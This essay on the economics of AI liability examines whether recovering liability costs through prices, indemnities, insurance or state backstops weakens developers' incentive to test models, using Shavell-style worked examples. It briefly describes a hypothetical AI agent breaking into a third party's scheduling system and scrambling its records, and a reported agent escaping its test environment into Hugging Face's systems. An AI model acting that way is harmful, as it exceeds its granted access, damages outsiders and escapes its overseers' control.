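# Do recoverable third-party liability costs weaken AI developers' incentives to manage risk?

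## What it means for a liability cost to be recoverable

Third-party liability is a duty to pay damages to someone outside the contract between a seller and a buyer, such as a pedestrian hit by a trucking company's driver. Firms that train AI models (developers) and firms that use those models in a product or service (deployers) now face it too. A liability cost is recoverable when the firm that pays it can get some or all of the money back from someone else. The standard worry is what economists call moral hazard, meaning that a firm will take less care to prevent harm when someone else bears the loss.

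In a hypothetical case, a freight company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to book loading slots at a port. The agent runs on a model the company licenses from a developer. When the agent finds every slot taken, it gets into the scheduling system of a cold-storage business at the same port and scrambles its records. Food worth $40 million spoils. The cold-storage business has never bought anything from the freight company or the developer.

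Suppose a fault in an AI model harms a port, and the port sues the freight company that licensed the model and wins $40 million. The license contains an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's liability, which requires the developer to repay the freight company $30 million. The developer's insurance policy has a retention of $5 million, the part of a loss that the developer must bear itself, so the developer pays $5 million of the $40 million loss and its insurer pays $25 million. At renewal the insurer raises the premium, and the developer raises its prices to cover the increase if competition allows. If the same fault had struck hundreds of ports in one week, the liability could have exceeded both the insurer's limit and everything the developer owns. The victims would then not have been fully compensated unless a government paid the rest.

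Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes a real incident of the same kind, in which an OpenAI agent under test escaped its controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court could also divide such a bill in other ways. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that might be held liable: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Srinivasan (2026) adds that one task may now pass through agents from several providers, which makes it harder to identify the single chain from developer to deployer to user that most legal proposals assume.

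### What a firm owes to strangers

The cold-storage business can sue without a contract because a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as a 2024 article in Lawfare explains. Firms in the AI supply chain can use warranties, indemnities and limitation clauses to move the cost among themselves, but Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that contracts are less useful to a victim who never signed one. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) make an exception for harm to outsiders in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which would otherwise give developers, users and intermediaries wide latitude to allocate liability by contract.

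Third parties also lack a protection that customers have. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, Shavell (2005) points out that customers who can see a product's risk will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even if no court ever makes it pay. The cold-storage business buys nothing from the developer, so its protection comes from liability, regulation and the developer's concern for its reputation. This is why it matters who ultimately pays the liability cost.

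Under strict liability the firm pays for every accident it causes, but under negligence it pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. Care means how cautiously a firm does something, which for a developer covers testing, safeguards and monitoring after release. Activity level means how much of it the firm does, which for a developer covers how many models it releases, to how many users, and with how much access to other people's systems.

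Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first analyzed the difference it makes whether a product's price includes the cost of the harm it causes. Suppose a product costs $10 per unit to make, proper care adds $1, and each unit still causes $2 of expected harm to strangers despite that care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm and the price rises to $13. Under negligence, the careful firm owes nothing and sells at $11, so customers buy more than they would if the price covered the harm. Under either rule, if it works perfectly, the firm spends the $1 on care.

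A firm that has met the negligence standard has no liability cost to recover, and in Shavell's model it would not buy liability insurance. In practice, firms do buy it because courts make mistakes about who was careful, so the question of recovery arises under negligence as well as strict liability.

Negligence is the default liability rule for AI in the United States. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) defends it against Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability. Weil argues that negligence cannot cover a harm that no known precaution would have prevented, because a court cannot identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and that courts have already said the same about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. If he is right, whether a choice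 counts as care or activity depends partly on how it is described, and negligence liability can influence some choices that economists would classify as activity.

### Six routes by which the money comes back

A firm may recover a liability cost through its prices or regulated rates, or from a contract partner, an insurer, an industry pool or the state. The effect on the firm's incentive to take care depends on who finally pays, whether that payer can monitor the firm, and whether the firm keeps what it saves by avoiding harm.

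Every firm uses price pass-through, which means charging customers in advance for the liability it expects. Customers bear the cost and cannot monitor a developer's safety work, but they hardly need to, because the developer gains by reducing its damages. Suppose a developer expects $10 million a year in damages and sets its prices to cover them. If it spends $2 million more on testing and its damages fall to $4 million, it is $4 million better off until competition brings prices down. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, counts this ability to spread costs through prices as a reason to hold developers accountable. Recovering last year's loss is harder, because a developer that raises prices to do so will lose customers to rivals that had no such loss, provided it has real rivals.

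A public commission that sets a utility's prices may let the utility recover damages it has already paid by adding them to customers' bills, as California's electric utilities have sought to do after wildfires. This is loss reimbursement, in which the firm gets back its actual loss afterward. If damages fall from $10 million to $4 million, customers save $6 million and the utility saves nothing. The commission can refuse recovery to a utility that behaved badly, if it can detect the bad behavior. AI developers set their own prices, so the utility case is only an analogy for them.

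Under a contractual indemnity, the other party to the contract pays, and it sees only part of the risk it is covering. A deployer knows what access it gave the agent but little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer is in the reverse position. An indemnity can therefore improve care when the firm that could have prevented the harm more cheaply is the one paying, and weaken care when that firm is the one protected. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that for AI the cheaper preventer is usually the developer. Herbosch would keep users liable when they know a tool's error rate and rely on it anyway.

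An insurer pays claims out of premiums collected from all its policyholders, and it has more ways than most payers to monitor and influence the firms it covers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists deductibles, premiums fitted to the individual firm, monitoring, conditions on cover, and refusal to pay when the policyholder breaks the terms. Shavell shows that if the insurer can observe how much care a firm takes, a fully insured firm behaves as though it bore the loss itself, because its premium falls as it becomes safer. If the insurer can't observe this, the firm does best to buy only partial cover, and the uninsured part leaves it some incentive to take care. Setting aside one's own money (self-insurance) is not recovery, and neither, in substance, is buying a policy from a captive, an insurance company that the insured firm owns.

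In an industry pool or a mutual (an insurer owned by the firms it insures), competitors pay for one another's accidents. They therefore have a direct reason to care about each other's precautions, and they have the expertise to judge them. But a developer may be more reluctant to show its test results to competitors than to anyone else.

Finally, taxpayers pay when the state has promised to cover losses, usually above a set level. Individual taxpayers cannot monitor the firm, but the state can if the law gives it inspectors or lets it charge a premium that rises with the risk. Without either, the promise only relieves the firm of the cost of the worst outcomes. An unspoken expectation of a bailout, which Trout calls charity hazard, has the same effect.

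### Why nobody can put a number on the liability

Courts set ordinary damages by the amount of harm, with no upper limit unless a statute sets one. A cap in a license binds only the firms that signed it, so it does not limit the cold-storage business's claim.

Likely costs are hard to estimate because insurers have little loss history. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers also lacked reliable records and the risks kept changing. Cyber cover became available as incidents accumulated, but EconoFact expects past AI losses to be poor predictors of the most important future ones because the technology is changing so quickly.

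Losses are also harder to insure when many deployments share one model. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that few policyholders have losses in the same year. A flaw in a widely used model can hurt the customers of a thousand deployers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which maps 55 published AI threats against 26 insurance products, lists this accumulation of losses among the problems that standard insurance tools handle poorly. Insurers protect themselves with limits per claim. In Trout's example, a policy that pays at most $5 million per claim pays $5 million in total when a single data breach leads to fifty lawsuits, and the firm bears the rest.

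The law is unsettled too. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, describes three camps in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*: one would apply product liability to AI, another would apply negligence, and the third, which includes Lior, favors strict liability. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that existing law can resolve most disputes over AI harms and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026)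 notes that few cases have yet reached the English courts to test the statement. Recovery also depends on the type of loss. Negligence plainly covers spoiled food, which is property damage, but the cold-storage business would have had a weaker claim if it had lost only bookings. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

Some possible losses are also larger than any firm could pay. Ramakrishnan describes scenarios of misuse and malfunction in which full compensation would bankrupt even the richest developer. Insurance would not cover losses that large either. Trout estimates that no single company has assembled more than $20 billion of cover, compared with a surplus of about $1.1 trillion backing all property and casualty insurance in the United States.

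### Less careful than what?

The claim that recovery makes firms careless has to be judged against one of three possible baselines. Under full liability, the firm pays for all the harm it does. Under liability limited by its assets, it pays until it has nothing left. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it owes more than it can pay, and the amount it can't pay has no effect on its choices. Under no liability, the firm pays nothing because a statute shields it, the courts find no duty, or nobody can trace the harm to it.

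Suppose a developer owns $2 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its expected cost would be $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $50 million. But it can lose only what it owns, so its expected cost is $20 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $10 million, compared with nothing if it had no liability.

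Suppose a law now requires the developer to insure the whole $10 billion. This can strengthen the developer's incentive to take care or remove it, depending on whether the premium reflects the developer's risk. An insurer that can measure the risk charges $100 million (leaving its own expenses aside), and $50 million once the risk has halved. The developer then has as much reason to take care as under full liability, and five times as much as it had before it bought the policy. An insurer that cannot tell a safe developer from a reckless one charges $100 million either way. Safety work then saves the developer nothing, just as with no liability, although a bill of that size may still persuade it not to release the model.

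Evidence gathered against one baseline therefore does not carry over to another. A large developer can pay in full for a harm the size of the port case, so full liability is the sensible comparison there. For a catastrophe, the comparison should be a firm that can lose only its assets. Trout compares insurance with markets, liability and self-interest as they actually operate without it, distortions included, which leaves much more room for insurance to help than a comparison with ideal full liability would. The baseline of no liability matters because, as Weil and Arnold point out, a firm that never expects to pay has no reason to insure, and even compulsory premiums would stop tracking the risk if courts did not make firms pay for harm.

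Money is also only part of the incentive under any of the three. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work that found the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do. An insurer can reimburse the damages but can't restore the company's reputation, so a developer that recovers all its damages may still take some care.

### Reasons to allow recovery anyway

Liability insurance may be worth having even if it reduces care. The classic reason is that people and small firms dislike large risks and gain by spreading them. In Shavell's model, this holds even when insurers cannot observe care. Injurers buy partial cover and take somewhat less care than is ideal, but government restrictions on liability insurance would make matters worse. Governments have not always agreed. Some countries delayed the sale of liability insurance for fear of its effect on incentives, the Soviet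 Union prohibited it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid cover for punitive damages. The argument is weaker for a giant developer than for a start-up with one product, since large firms already spread risk across their own operations. Trout notes that large firms often buy insurance for the claims handling and loss prevention that come with it.

Victims also have an interest in recovery. If the $2 billion developer does $10 billion of harm, they collect twenty cents on the dollar without insurance and the full amount with it, regardless of how the policy affects the developer's care. But compensation alone is a poor reason to use the courts. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, and a victim's own insurance could deliver the payment more cheaply. The expense is justified mainly if lawsuits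 also make firms more careful, so a recovery scheme that pays victims well but leaves firms indifferent to accidents loses most of that justification.

Herbosch offers a third ground, that AI development may bring benefits that neither developers nor today's users can capture, such as fewer road deaths once self-driving cars improve. Firms that bear all the harm but keep only part of the benefit will develop too little AI, so he concludes that society should carry part of the risk in some cases. Ramakrishnan starts from the same premise but prefers a negligence rule, under which careful developers are not liable, to a public fund. He sees a case for public compensation if AI remakes the economy, but doubts that it should be limited to injuries caused by AI. Shavell defends the insurance market on the assumption that injured third parties are always fully compensated, which would not hold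 for the largest AI losses.

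## How recovery changes the care a solvent firm takes

A solvent firm can pay any damages a court might award against it. Economists mostly study its behavior with a model that Steven Shavell developed in two papers. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell 1979) compares insurers that can observe their policyholders' care with insurers that cannot. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) extends the comparison to firms that owe damages to others, under both strict liability and negligence.

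The firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. An accident does harm h, and its probability p(x) falls as x rises. A firm that pays for all the harm it does will choose the x that minimizes x + p(x)h, which is also the best choice for society. If the firm gets back a share r of what it pays for harm, it minimizes x + (1 − r) × p(x)h instead.

Suppose an AI developer's model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $1 billion, and $5 million of extra testing would cut that chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so society would gain $10 million from testing that costs $5 million. If the developer recovers a share r of its liability costs, it gains only (1 − r) × $10 million, so it pays for the testing only if r is below 50 percent.

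| Share recovered (r) | Developer's expected cost with testing | Without testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15m | $20m | Yes |
| 25% | $12.5m | $15m | Yes |
| 50% | $10m | $10m | Indifferent |
| 75% | $7.5m | $5m | No |
| 100% | $5m | $0 | No |

The threshold is 50 percent in this example, but in general it is one minus the ratio of the precaution's cost to the expected harm it prevents. For the same $10 million of harm, the firm would take a $1 million precaution until r reached 90 percent but would drop an $8 million precaution at 20 percent. As r rises, the firm therefore first drops the precautions that cost the most relative to the harm they prevent. If a firm can vary its care by degrees, its care declines gradually. A firm that bears the whole loss keeps spending until the last dollar prevents only $1 of expected harm, but a firm that recovers 75 percent stops when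 the last dollar still prevents $4.

### Prices charged in advance and losses repaid afterward

Price pass-through leaves r at zero. Suppose customers pay an extra $20 million a year because everyone in the industry expects damages of that size. A developer that tests spends $15 million of this on testing and expected damages, so it keeps $5 million, while one that doesn't test keeps nothing. Under loss reimbursement, testing costs the developer $5 million and saves it nothing.

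Strong competition also makes it hard for a developer to stay careless. If its rivals all test, the extra charge falls toward $15 million, and a developer that skips testing loses $5 million a year. Weak competition removes that pressure, although even a monopolist earns more by cutting its costs by $5 million.

A bigger problem with weak competition is that the firm may be able to raise prices after an accident to recoup its loss. Some firms have room to do this because they hold prices below the most profitable level to win market share or avoid attention from regulators. A textbook monopolist would gain nothing by it, because it already charges its most profitable price and a past loss doesn't change that price. Cost-plus contracts, in which the customer pays the supplier's actual costs plus a margin, can also let a firm recoup losses. A developer that expects to recoup 60 percent of any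 loss in these ways has an r of 60 percent, and it skips the testing.

Customers who can't see the risk do no damage to the incentive as long as the developer pays the damages, since the price then includes the cost whether or not they understand it. Their ignorance matters once they take over the liability, for instance by agreeing to indemnify the developer. Customers who could tell a tested model from an untested one would want $10 million off the price of the tested model and $20 million off the untested one, so testing would still save the developer $10 million. Customers who can't tell them apart will want the same discount on both, and the developer has no reason to test. (This leaves aside anything the customers could do to prevent the accident themselves.)

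### Premiums that follow care and premiums that don't

A fully insured firm still has a reason to take care if its premium falls as it becomes safer. In the running example, if the insurer can observe testing, it charges $10 million when the developer tests and $20 million when it doesn't. Including the $5 million cost of testing, the developer pays $15 million if it tests and $20 million if it doesn't, so it tests. If the insurer charges $20 million either way, the developer pays $25 million with testing and $20 million without, so it stops testing.

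The insurer in the flat-premium case has little choice but to charge $20 million. If it trusted the developer and charged $10 million, the developer would skip the testing and claims would average $20 million a year. The developer is also worse off, because its costs would fall from $20 million to $15 million if it could prove to the insurer that it tests.

Partial cover can restore the developer's incentive to test. Suppose the policy pays 40 percent of any loss, so that the developer bears $600 million. Testing now saves the developer $6 million in expected losses and costs $5 million, so it tests. The insurer can predict this without inspecting anything, so it charges $4 million for a 1 percent chance of paying $400 million. The developer's expected cost returns to $15 million, but the developer still risks losing $600 million. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*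 gives a similar example of a person with $150,000 who faces a possible $100,000 liability. Shavell calculates that 60 percent cover suits that person better than full cover. He adds that some injurers will dislike the uninsured risk so much that they prefer a policy under which they don't take the precaution.

Doctors don't behave as this theory predicts. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that physicians typically carry almost complete cover, although an insurer can hardly watch every consultation. Her explanation is that an insurer that pays only part of a claim has less reason to fight it, so doctors who shared the payout would get a weaker legal defense. If AI developers value a strong defense as much, they may also want to bear less of each claim themselves than would best encourage them to take care.

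Most insurers can observe some precautions but not others. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, describes an insurer that puts two frontier AI labs in the same price tier although only one of them runs rigorous evaluations. Suppose such an insurer knows that half of all labs test but can't tell which, and charges every lab $15 million. A lab that spends $5 million on testing then pays $20 million in total, while a lab that doesn't test pays only the $15 million premium, so labs that test have a reason to stop testing. The memo also warns that insured labs may shift their effort toward controls that are easy to display but less relevant to the hazard.

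Insurers can also raise the premium after a claim, without inspecting the firm, and Shavell notes that this gives even a fully insured firm some incentive to take care. For rare accidents, the increase would have to be very large. Testing lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it is worth spending $5 million on only if an accident would add more than $500 million to later premiums. That is $50 million a year for over ten years, ignoring interest, and the developer must be unable to avoid the increase by changing insurers or dropping its cover. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, adds that pricing on past claims is often impractical when harm takes years to appear, because today's claims may be a poor guide to the firm's current behavior.

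Some authors argue that insurance can make firms more careful than they would be without it. An article from the Cato Institute contrasts this view with that of the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 1983 that more insurance means less incentive to avoid the insured event. The article argues that insurance makes a vague threat of liability concrete. That could well make a firm more careful if it ignores or underestimates the threat. But a solvent firm that already takes the threat seriously gains $10 million from testing without insurance and the same amount with a perfectly fitted premium, so insurance can at best leave its incentive unchanged.

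Shavell thinks insurers can more plausibly observe activity levels, such as how many miles someone drives or how much oil a company ships, than how carefully they do it. An insurer might likewise charge an AI developer according to how much its model is used. Such a premium would discourage risky deployment even if it gave the developer no added reason to test the model.

### Refusing recovery to careless firms

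An insurer that can't monitor a firm's care before an accident may still be able to investigate it afterwards. Shavell points out that a policy can then offer full cover only if the firm took an agreed level of care, and that this also gives the firm the right incentive. A utility commission's power to refuse recovery can serve the same purpose.

Suppose the payer covers the developer's whole loss if the developer tested, but refuses recovery with probability q if the developer did not. A developer that skips testing expects to pay q × $20 million, and testing costs $5 million, so the developer tests if q exceeds 25 percent. The payer can miss most careless firms and still induce care, because the ones it catches bear the entire $1,000 million loss, even if testing would not have prevented the accident.

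The threshold for q is higher if the payer sometimes refuses careful firms by mistake. With a probability e of such a refusal, a developer that tests has an expected cost of $5 million plus e × $10 million, and q must exceed 25 percent plus half of e. A payer that wrongly refuses one careful firm in five must therefore catch more than 35 percent of the careless ones. If the payer never refuses a careful firm and a retention leaves the developer with 20 percent of any loss, q needs to exceed only about 19 percent.

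Parsons explains that, in practice, insurers find it hard to write an exclusion for recklessness that works, and that where insurance is compulsory they may have to pay even for proven recklessness, because the law gives priority to compensating the victim. Recklessness is also harder to establish when harm builds up slowly, because investigators have to reconstruct what the firm knew and did over many years, whereas a sudden explosion gives them an event to examine. Lando (2020), in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule Over Strict Liability*, argues that a legal obstacle under strict liability also restricts insurers' use of exemptions from cover, and he counts this in favor of negligence.

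Under negligence, the court judges the developer's conduct before the question of recovery arises. If the court requires the $5 million of testing, a developer could skip it and buy a policy that covers its negligence, but that policy would cost $20 million. Firms still buy insurance because courts can err and because firms can't fully control their employees. Shavell expects policies to cover employees' lapses and to exclude choices the firm controls, such as a corporate decision to ignore a safety rule. When a policy's wording is unclear, he wants courts to consider how much control the firm had over the careless act.

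Fear of a mistaken verdict can also make firms too careful, as when doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves in court. Shavell thinks insurance should reduce this excess caution. So when a firm spends less on precautions after buying insurance, society is not always worse off.

### When the firm can also recover its spending on care

Now suppose the developer can also recover a share s of what it spends on testing. It then compares a testing cost of (1 − s) × $5 million with a saving of (1 − r) × $10 million. If both shares are 90 percent, testing costs it $0.5 million and saves it $1 million, so it tests. It would not test if it could recover 90 percent of its losses but none of its testing costs. At that level of loss recovery, it tests if s is above 80 percent.

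If the developer recovers 100 percent of both its losses and its spending on care, it has nothing to gain or lose from taking more or less care. If it recovers a larger share of its spending on care than of its losses, it will spend too much. For example, a developer that bears its losses in full but recovers 80 percent of its testing costs would be willing to spend up to $50 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm, because it would pay only $10 million of the testing costs itself.

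Whoever reimburses spending on care also has to decide what counts as care. Developers get invoices for audits and safety equipment, but not for the revenue they lose by delaying a release. A developer that can recover only invoiced spending will favor an audit over a delay, even when the delay would prevent more harm.

### Parsons's four effects of liability insurance

In the basic model, only the insured firm reacts to the insurance, and the accident costs $1,000 million whoever pays. Christopher Parsons of Cass Business School in London instead looks for moral hazard among policyholders, claimants, courts, lawmakers and insurers. He defines it broadly, as the risk that liability insurance will change the behavior of anyone involved in a way that is bad for insurers or society.

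Policyholders may become careless. In France, where insurers began covering driving accidents in the 1820s, this worry led to attempts to suppress the policies, which insurers fought until a senior tribunal upheld the policies in 1845. Parsons thinks the worry no longer defeats the case for liability insurance, partly because accidents cost firms much more than their insurers repay. He cites a 1994 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which suggested that a firm paying £1 million in premiums to insure against injuries to its employees probably faced a true cost of £8 million to £36 million. In the running example, if an accident would cost a fully insured developer more than $500 million in losses that no policy covers, the developer would still test, even on a flat premium. The British ratio probably overstates the effect for harm to strangers, though, because a factory accident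 disrupts the firm's own work and an accident elsewhere may not.

Parsons also warns against generalizing from car insurance. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful however much insurance they carry, because they may well be hurt in a crash they cause. A manufacturer doesn't face that risk when its product injures a customer.

Claimants may sue because there is insurance to collect. Parsons finds evidence of this in insurance for company directors. Some American claimants have bought small shareholdings in failing companies in order to sue the directors, expecting insurers to settle rather than pay for a defense. In the early 1980s, several American banks sued their own employees over bad loans, which turned trading losses into insurance claims. *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020) finds outsiders creating losses in this way across many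 kinds of insurance, including kidnapping cover. A British royal commission estimated in 1978 that 88 percent of personal injury claims were against insured defendants, but Parsons notes that this proves little, since the people most likely to cause accidents are also the most likely to carry insurance.

For AI, the memo on mandatory insurance expects claimants to pursue model developers when the company that built the application can't pay. According to the memo, more genuine victims would be compensated, but there would also be more weak claims. If insurance raised expected claims by a quarter, the developer's expected damages without testing would rise from $20 million to $25 million, and testing would prevent $12.5 million of them instead of $10 million. This would give the developer a stronger reason to test if its premium depended on its care, but with a flat premium it would only pay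 more.

Courts and legislatures may extend liability when they know that an insurer will pay. Parsons describes a British judge who ordered an 82-year-old man to compensate a young intruder he had shot, then responded to public outrage by noting that the man was insured. How often this happens is disputed. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton reviewed British decisions and concluded that, with very few exceptions, judges ignore insurance. According to the AI memo, the best mock-jury research found that talk of insurance had at most a weak or inconsistent effect on the size of awards. The influence on legislation is easier to see. In 1962, Parliament let spouses sue each other on the understanding that an insurer would usually pay.

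Insurers may lower their own standards. Some liability claims arrive decades after an insurer sells the policy, when the underwriter who priced it has retired. An insurer new to employers' liability is especially likely to charge too little, because it sees only accident claims at first. Disease claims, which may eventually make up half the total, come much later. Independent Insurance, a British company, reported claims equal to 61 percent of its employers' liability premiums in 1999, when five large competitors reported between 88 and 116 percent. It appeared successful but had enormous losses, and it later collapsed. In a survey Parsons ran in 2001, 80 percent of the British liability insurers that responded sold this cover mainly or only to support their other business, which may leave them little reason to invest in measuring risk precisely.

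Underpricing is a separate problem from flat pricing. The developer's incentive to test depends on how much testing lowers its premium. A flat premium removes that incentive whether it is $8 million or $20 million, but the $8 million premium also understates the product's annual running cost by $12 million, so the developer is likely to deploy it more widely.

### What the models assume

In the running example, the developer knows that testing cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it believed that testing would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it would value the testing at $2 million and skip it even if it could recover none of its liability costs. Banning insurance or indemnities would then not change its decision, but better evidence about the risk might.

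The basic model also assumes that victims always sue and that damages always equal the harm. Shavell acknowledges that injurers often escape liability because nobody can identify them as the cause or a lawsuit would cost too much. If the developer expects to pay in only 70 percent of accidents, testing saves it $7 million before any recovery, and the share of its liability costs it can recover and still have reason to test falls from 50 percent to about 29 percent. Modest recovery can therefore do more harm where developers already escape some liability.

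The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In a real company, the manager who skips a test may never see the insurance bill, so a change in the premium would have little effect on that manager's decisions unless the company charged it to their budget. Parsons observes that criminal penalties, unlike damages, often fall on individual directors, managers and employees, who may respond to them even when the company has recovered all its liability costs.

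This algebra doesn't give the values of r and q for real firms or show how strongly firms respond to them. Measuring how insurance affects the number of accidents requires comparing firms, or periods, with different amounts of cover. Shavell argues that liability insurance works tolerably well in practice, observing that insurers make over 90 percent of tort payments in the United States without apparent damage to the legal system. That observation doesn't show whether insurance causes many more accidents, since the legal system could still function if it did.

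## Models of losses too large to pay or to estimate

Suppose the developer owns only $400 million. Testing still costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would save $10 million for a developer that could pay for the whole accident. But this developer can't lose more than it has, so testing saves it only 1 percent of $400 million, or $4 million. That is less than the testing costs, so the developer skips it, even though it has no insurance, no indemnity and nobody to recover a loss from.

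Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes this case formally. Making liability unlimited or doubling the damages does not strengthen the incentives of a developer that $400 million in damages would bankrupt. In the running example, the developer tests only if it has more than $500 million to lose. The amount a company has to lose should include everything its owners would lose in bankruptcy, so a start-up with little cash but a valuable business may have more at stake than its cash.

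Low assets also encourage firms to engage in too much risky activity. Suppose a product earns $12 million a year before damages. Testing and the remaining expected harm together cost $15 million, so society would be better off without the product. But the developer with $400 million in assets expects to pay only $8 million in damages if it doesn't test, so it launches the product and expects to make $4 million.

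A firm in this position gains nothing from reducing the harm from an accident that would bankrupt it anyway. If the developer does no testing, a shutdown system that halved the loss to $500 million would save society $10 million a year but save the developer nothing. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study precautions that reduce the size of the harm and find that the best policy can be to ban judgment-proof injurers from the activity.

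### Negligence and the size of the firm

The example so far assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule that requires the testing, a developer that tests pays $5 million and owes nothing after an accident. If it skips the testing, it has a 2 percent chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $8 million a year for the developer with $400 million. That developer therefore tests, as would any developer with more than $250 million. Shavell finds more generally that insolvency weakens care under both rules, but less under negligence, because proper care removes the liability entirely.

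*Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance* (Faure, 2006) goes further, suggesting that insolvency matters under negligence only when care costs more than the injurer owns. This understates the problem. A developer with $200 million could easily afford the testing but would still skip it, because a 2 percent annual chance of losing $200 million has an expected cost of only $4 million a year.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also challenge the view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell treated care as effort that leaves the injurer's assets intact, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. Money spent on testing is no longer there for victims to collect, so if the firm goes bankrupt, they in effect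 bear part of the cost of testing. In the running example, this lowers the threshold under strict liability only from $500 million to $495 million, still far above the $250 million for negligence. The effect matters more when accidents are likely, and in some models judgment-proof injurers even take too much precaution. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, that cannot happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm.

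Firms can also choose to be judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $600 million in assets tests its model. If it borrows $200 million against its data center and pays the money out to shareholders, it stops testing, because the lender is repaid first and only $400 million remains for victims. Feess and Hege (2000), in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, show that strict liability on its own gives firms a reason to take on such secured debt. They cite a study by Wiggins and Ringleb that attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to firms avoiding liability. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, propose letting victims collect from shareholders personally. Shavell notes that extending liability to a parent company or other partner reduces risk to the extent that the partner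 has assets at stake and can control the firm.

### The effect of a cap

A cap on liability, set by law or contract, works like a shortage of assets. A solvent developer tests if the cap is $600 million, because testing saves it $6 million, but not if the cap is $400 million, because testing then saves it only $4 million. A cap has no effect if it exceeds the firm's assets, as a $600 million cap would for the developer that owns $400 million.

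For a $1 billion loss, a $600 million cap on what the developer pays weakens its incentive exactly as much as recovering 40 percent of an uncapped loss, but the cap leaves victims $400 million short. Combining a cap with recovery weakens the incentive further. With no cap, the developer stops testing once it can recover more than half its liability costs, and a $600 million cap lowers that threshold to a sixth.

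Caps also undermine schemes that cover a firm's whole loss but refuse recovery if it was careless. If the firm is liable for the full $1 billion, the payer has to refuse recovery to only just over 25 percent of careless firms to make the $5 million of testing worthwhile. With a $300 million cap, skipping the testing has an expected cost of at most $6 million (2 percent of $300 million), so the payer must refuse more than 83 percent of careless firms (5 divided by 6). The same figures apply if the developer's own assets, rather than a cap, limit what it pays.

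| Most the developer can lose | What testing saves it with no recovery | Does it test with no recovery? | Refusal rate needed if it otherwise recovers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10m | Yes | 25% |
| $600m | $6m | Yes | 42% |
| $400m | $4m | No | 63% |
| $300m | $3m | No | 83% |
| $200m | $2m | No | No rate is high enough |

Wrongful refusals make the problem worse. Under the $300 million cap, if the payer wrongly refuses one careful developer in three, even catching every careless one isn't enough. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by lifting the cap for careless firms. The required rate then returns to 25 percent, provided the firm has $1 billion in assets.

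The developer keeps testing under the $600 million cap only because every accident in this example costs exactly $1 billion. If instead nine accidents in ten cost $100 million and the tenth cost $9.1 billion, the average would still be $1 billion, but the developer would pay an average of only $150 million per accident under the cap. Testing would then save it $1.5 million, so it would stop testing. A developer with $1 billion in assets and no cap would also stop, because it would pay an average of $190 million. Whether a cap or a firm's assets are high enough to keep it testing depends on how much of the expected harm lies above that level, and nobody knows that for AI.

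### Compulsory insurance

The $400 million developer won't voluntarily insure the whole loss. Without insurance or testing, it expects to pay $8 million a year. With full insurance and testing, it would pay $15 million a year, even if the insurer gave it full credit for testing. Sixty percent of the premium would cover losses that exceed the developer's assets and that victims would otherwise bear. This is why Shavell and others have considered making insurance compulsory.

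If the law requires $1 billion of cover and the premium reflects testing, the $400 million developer tests. It also drops the product that earned $12 million, because it now bears the full expected cost.

With a flat premium of $20 million, the developer with $400 million still doesn't test, but one with $600 million that used to test now stops because the policy protects its assets. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $200 million must insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. Once insured, it may cut back on safety inspections or staff training that its insurer can't check. The mandate still has one benefit, since the $20 million premium keeps the least valuable products off the market.

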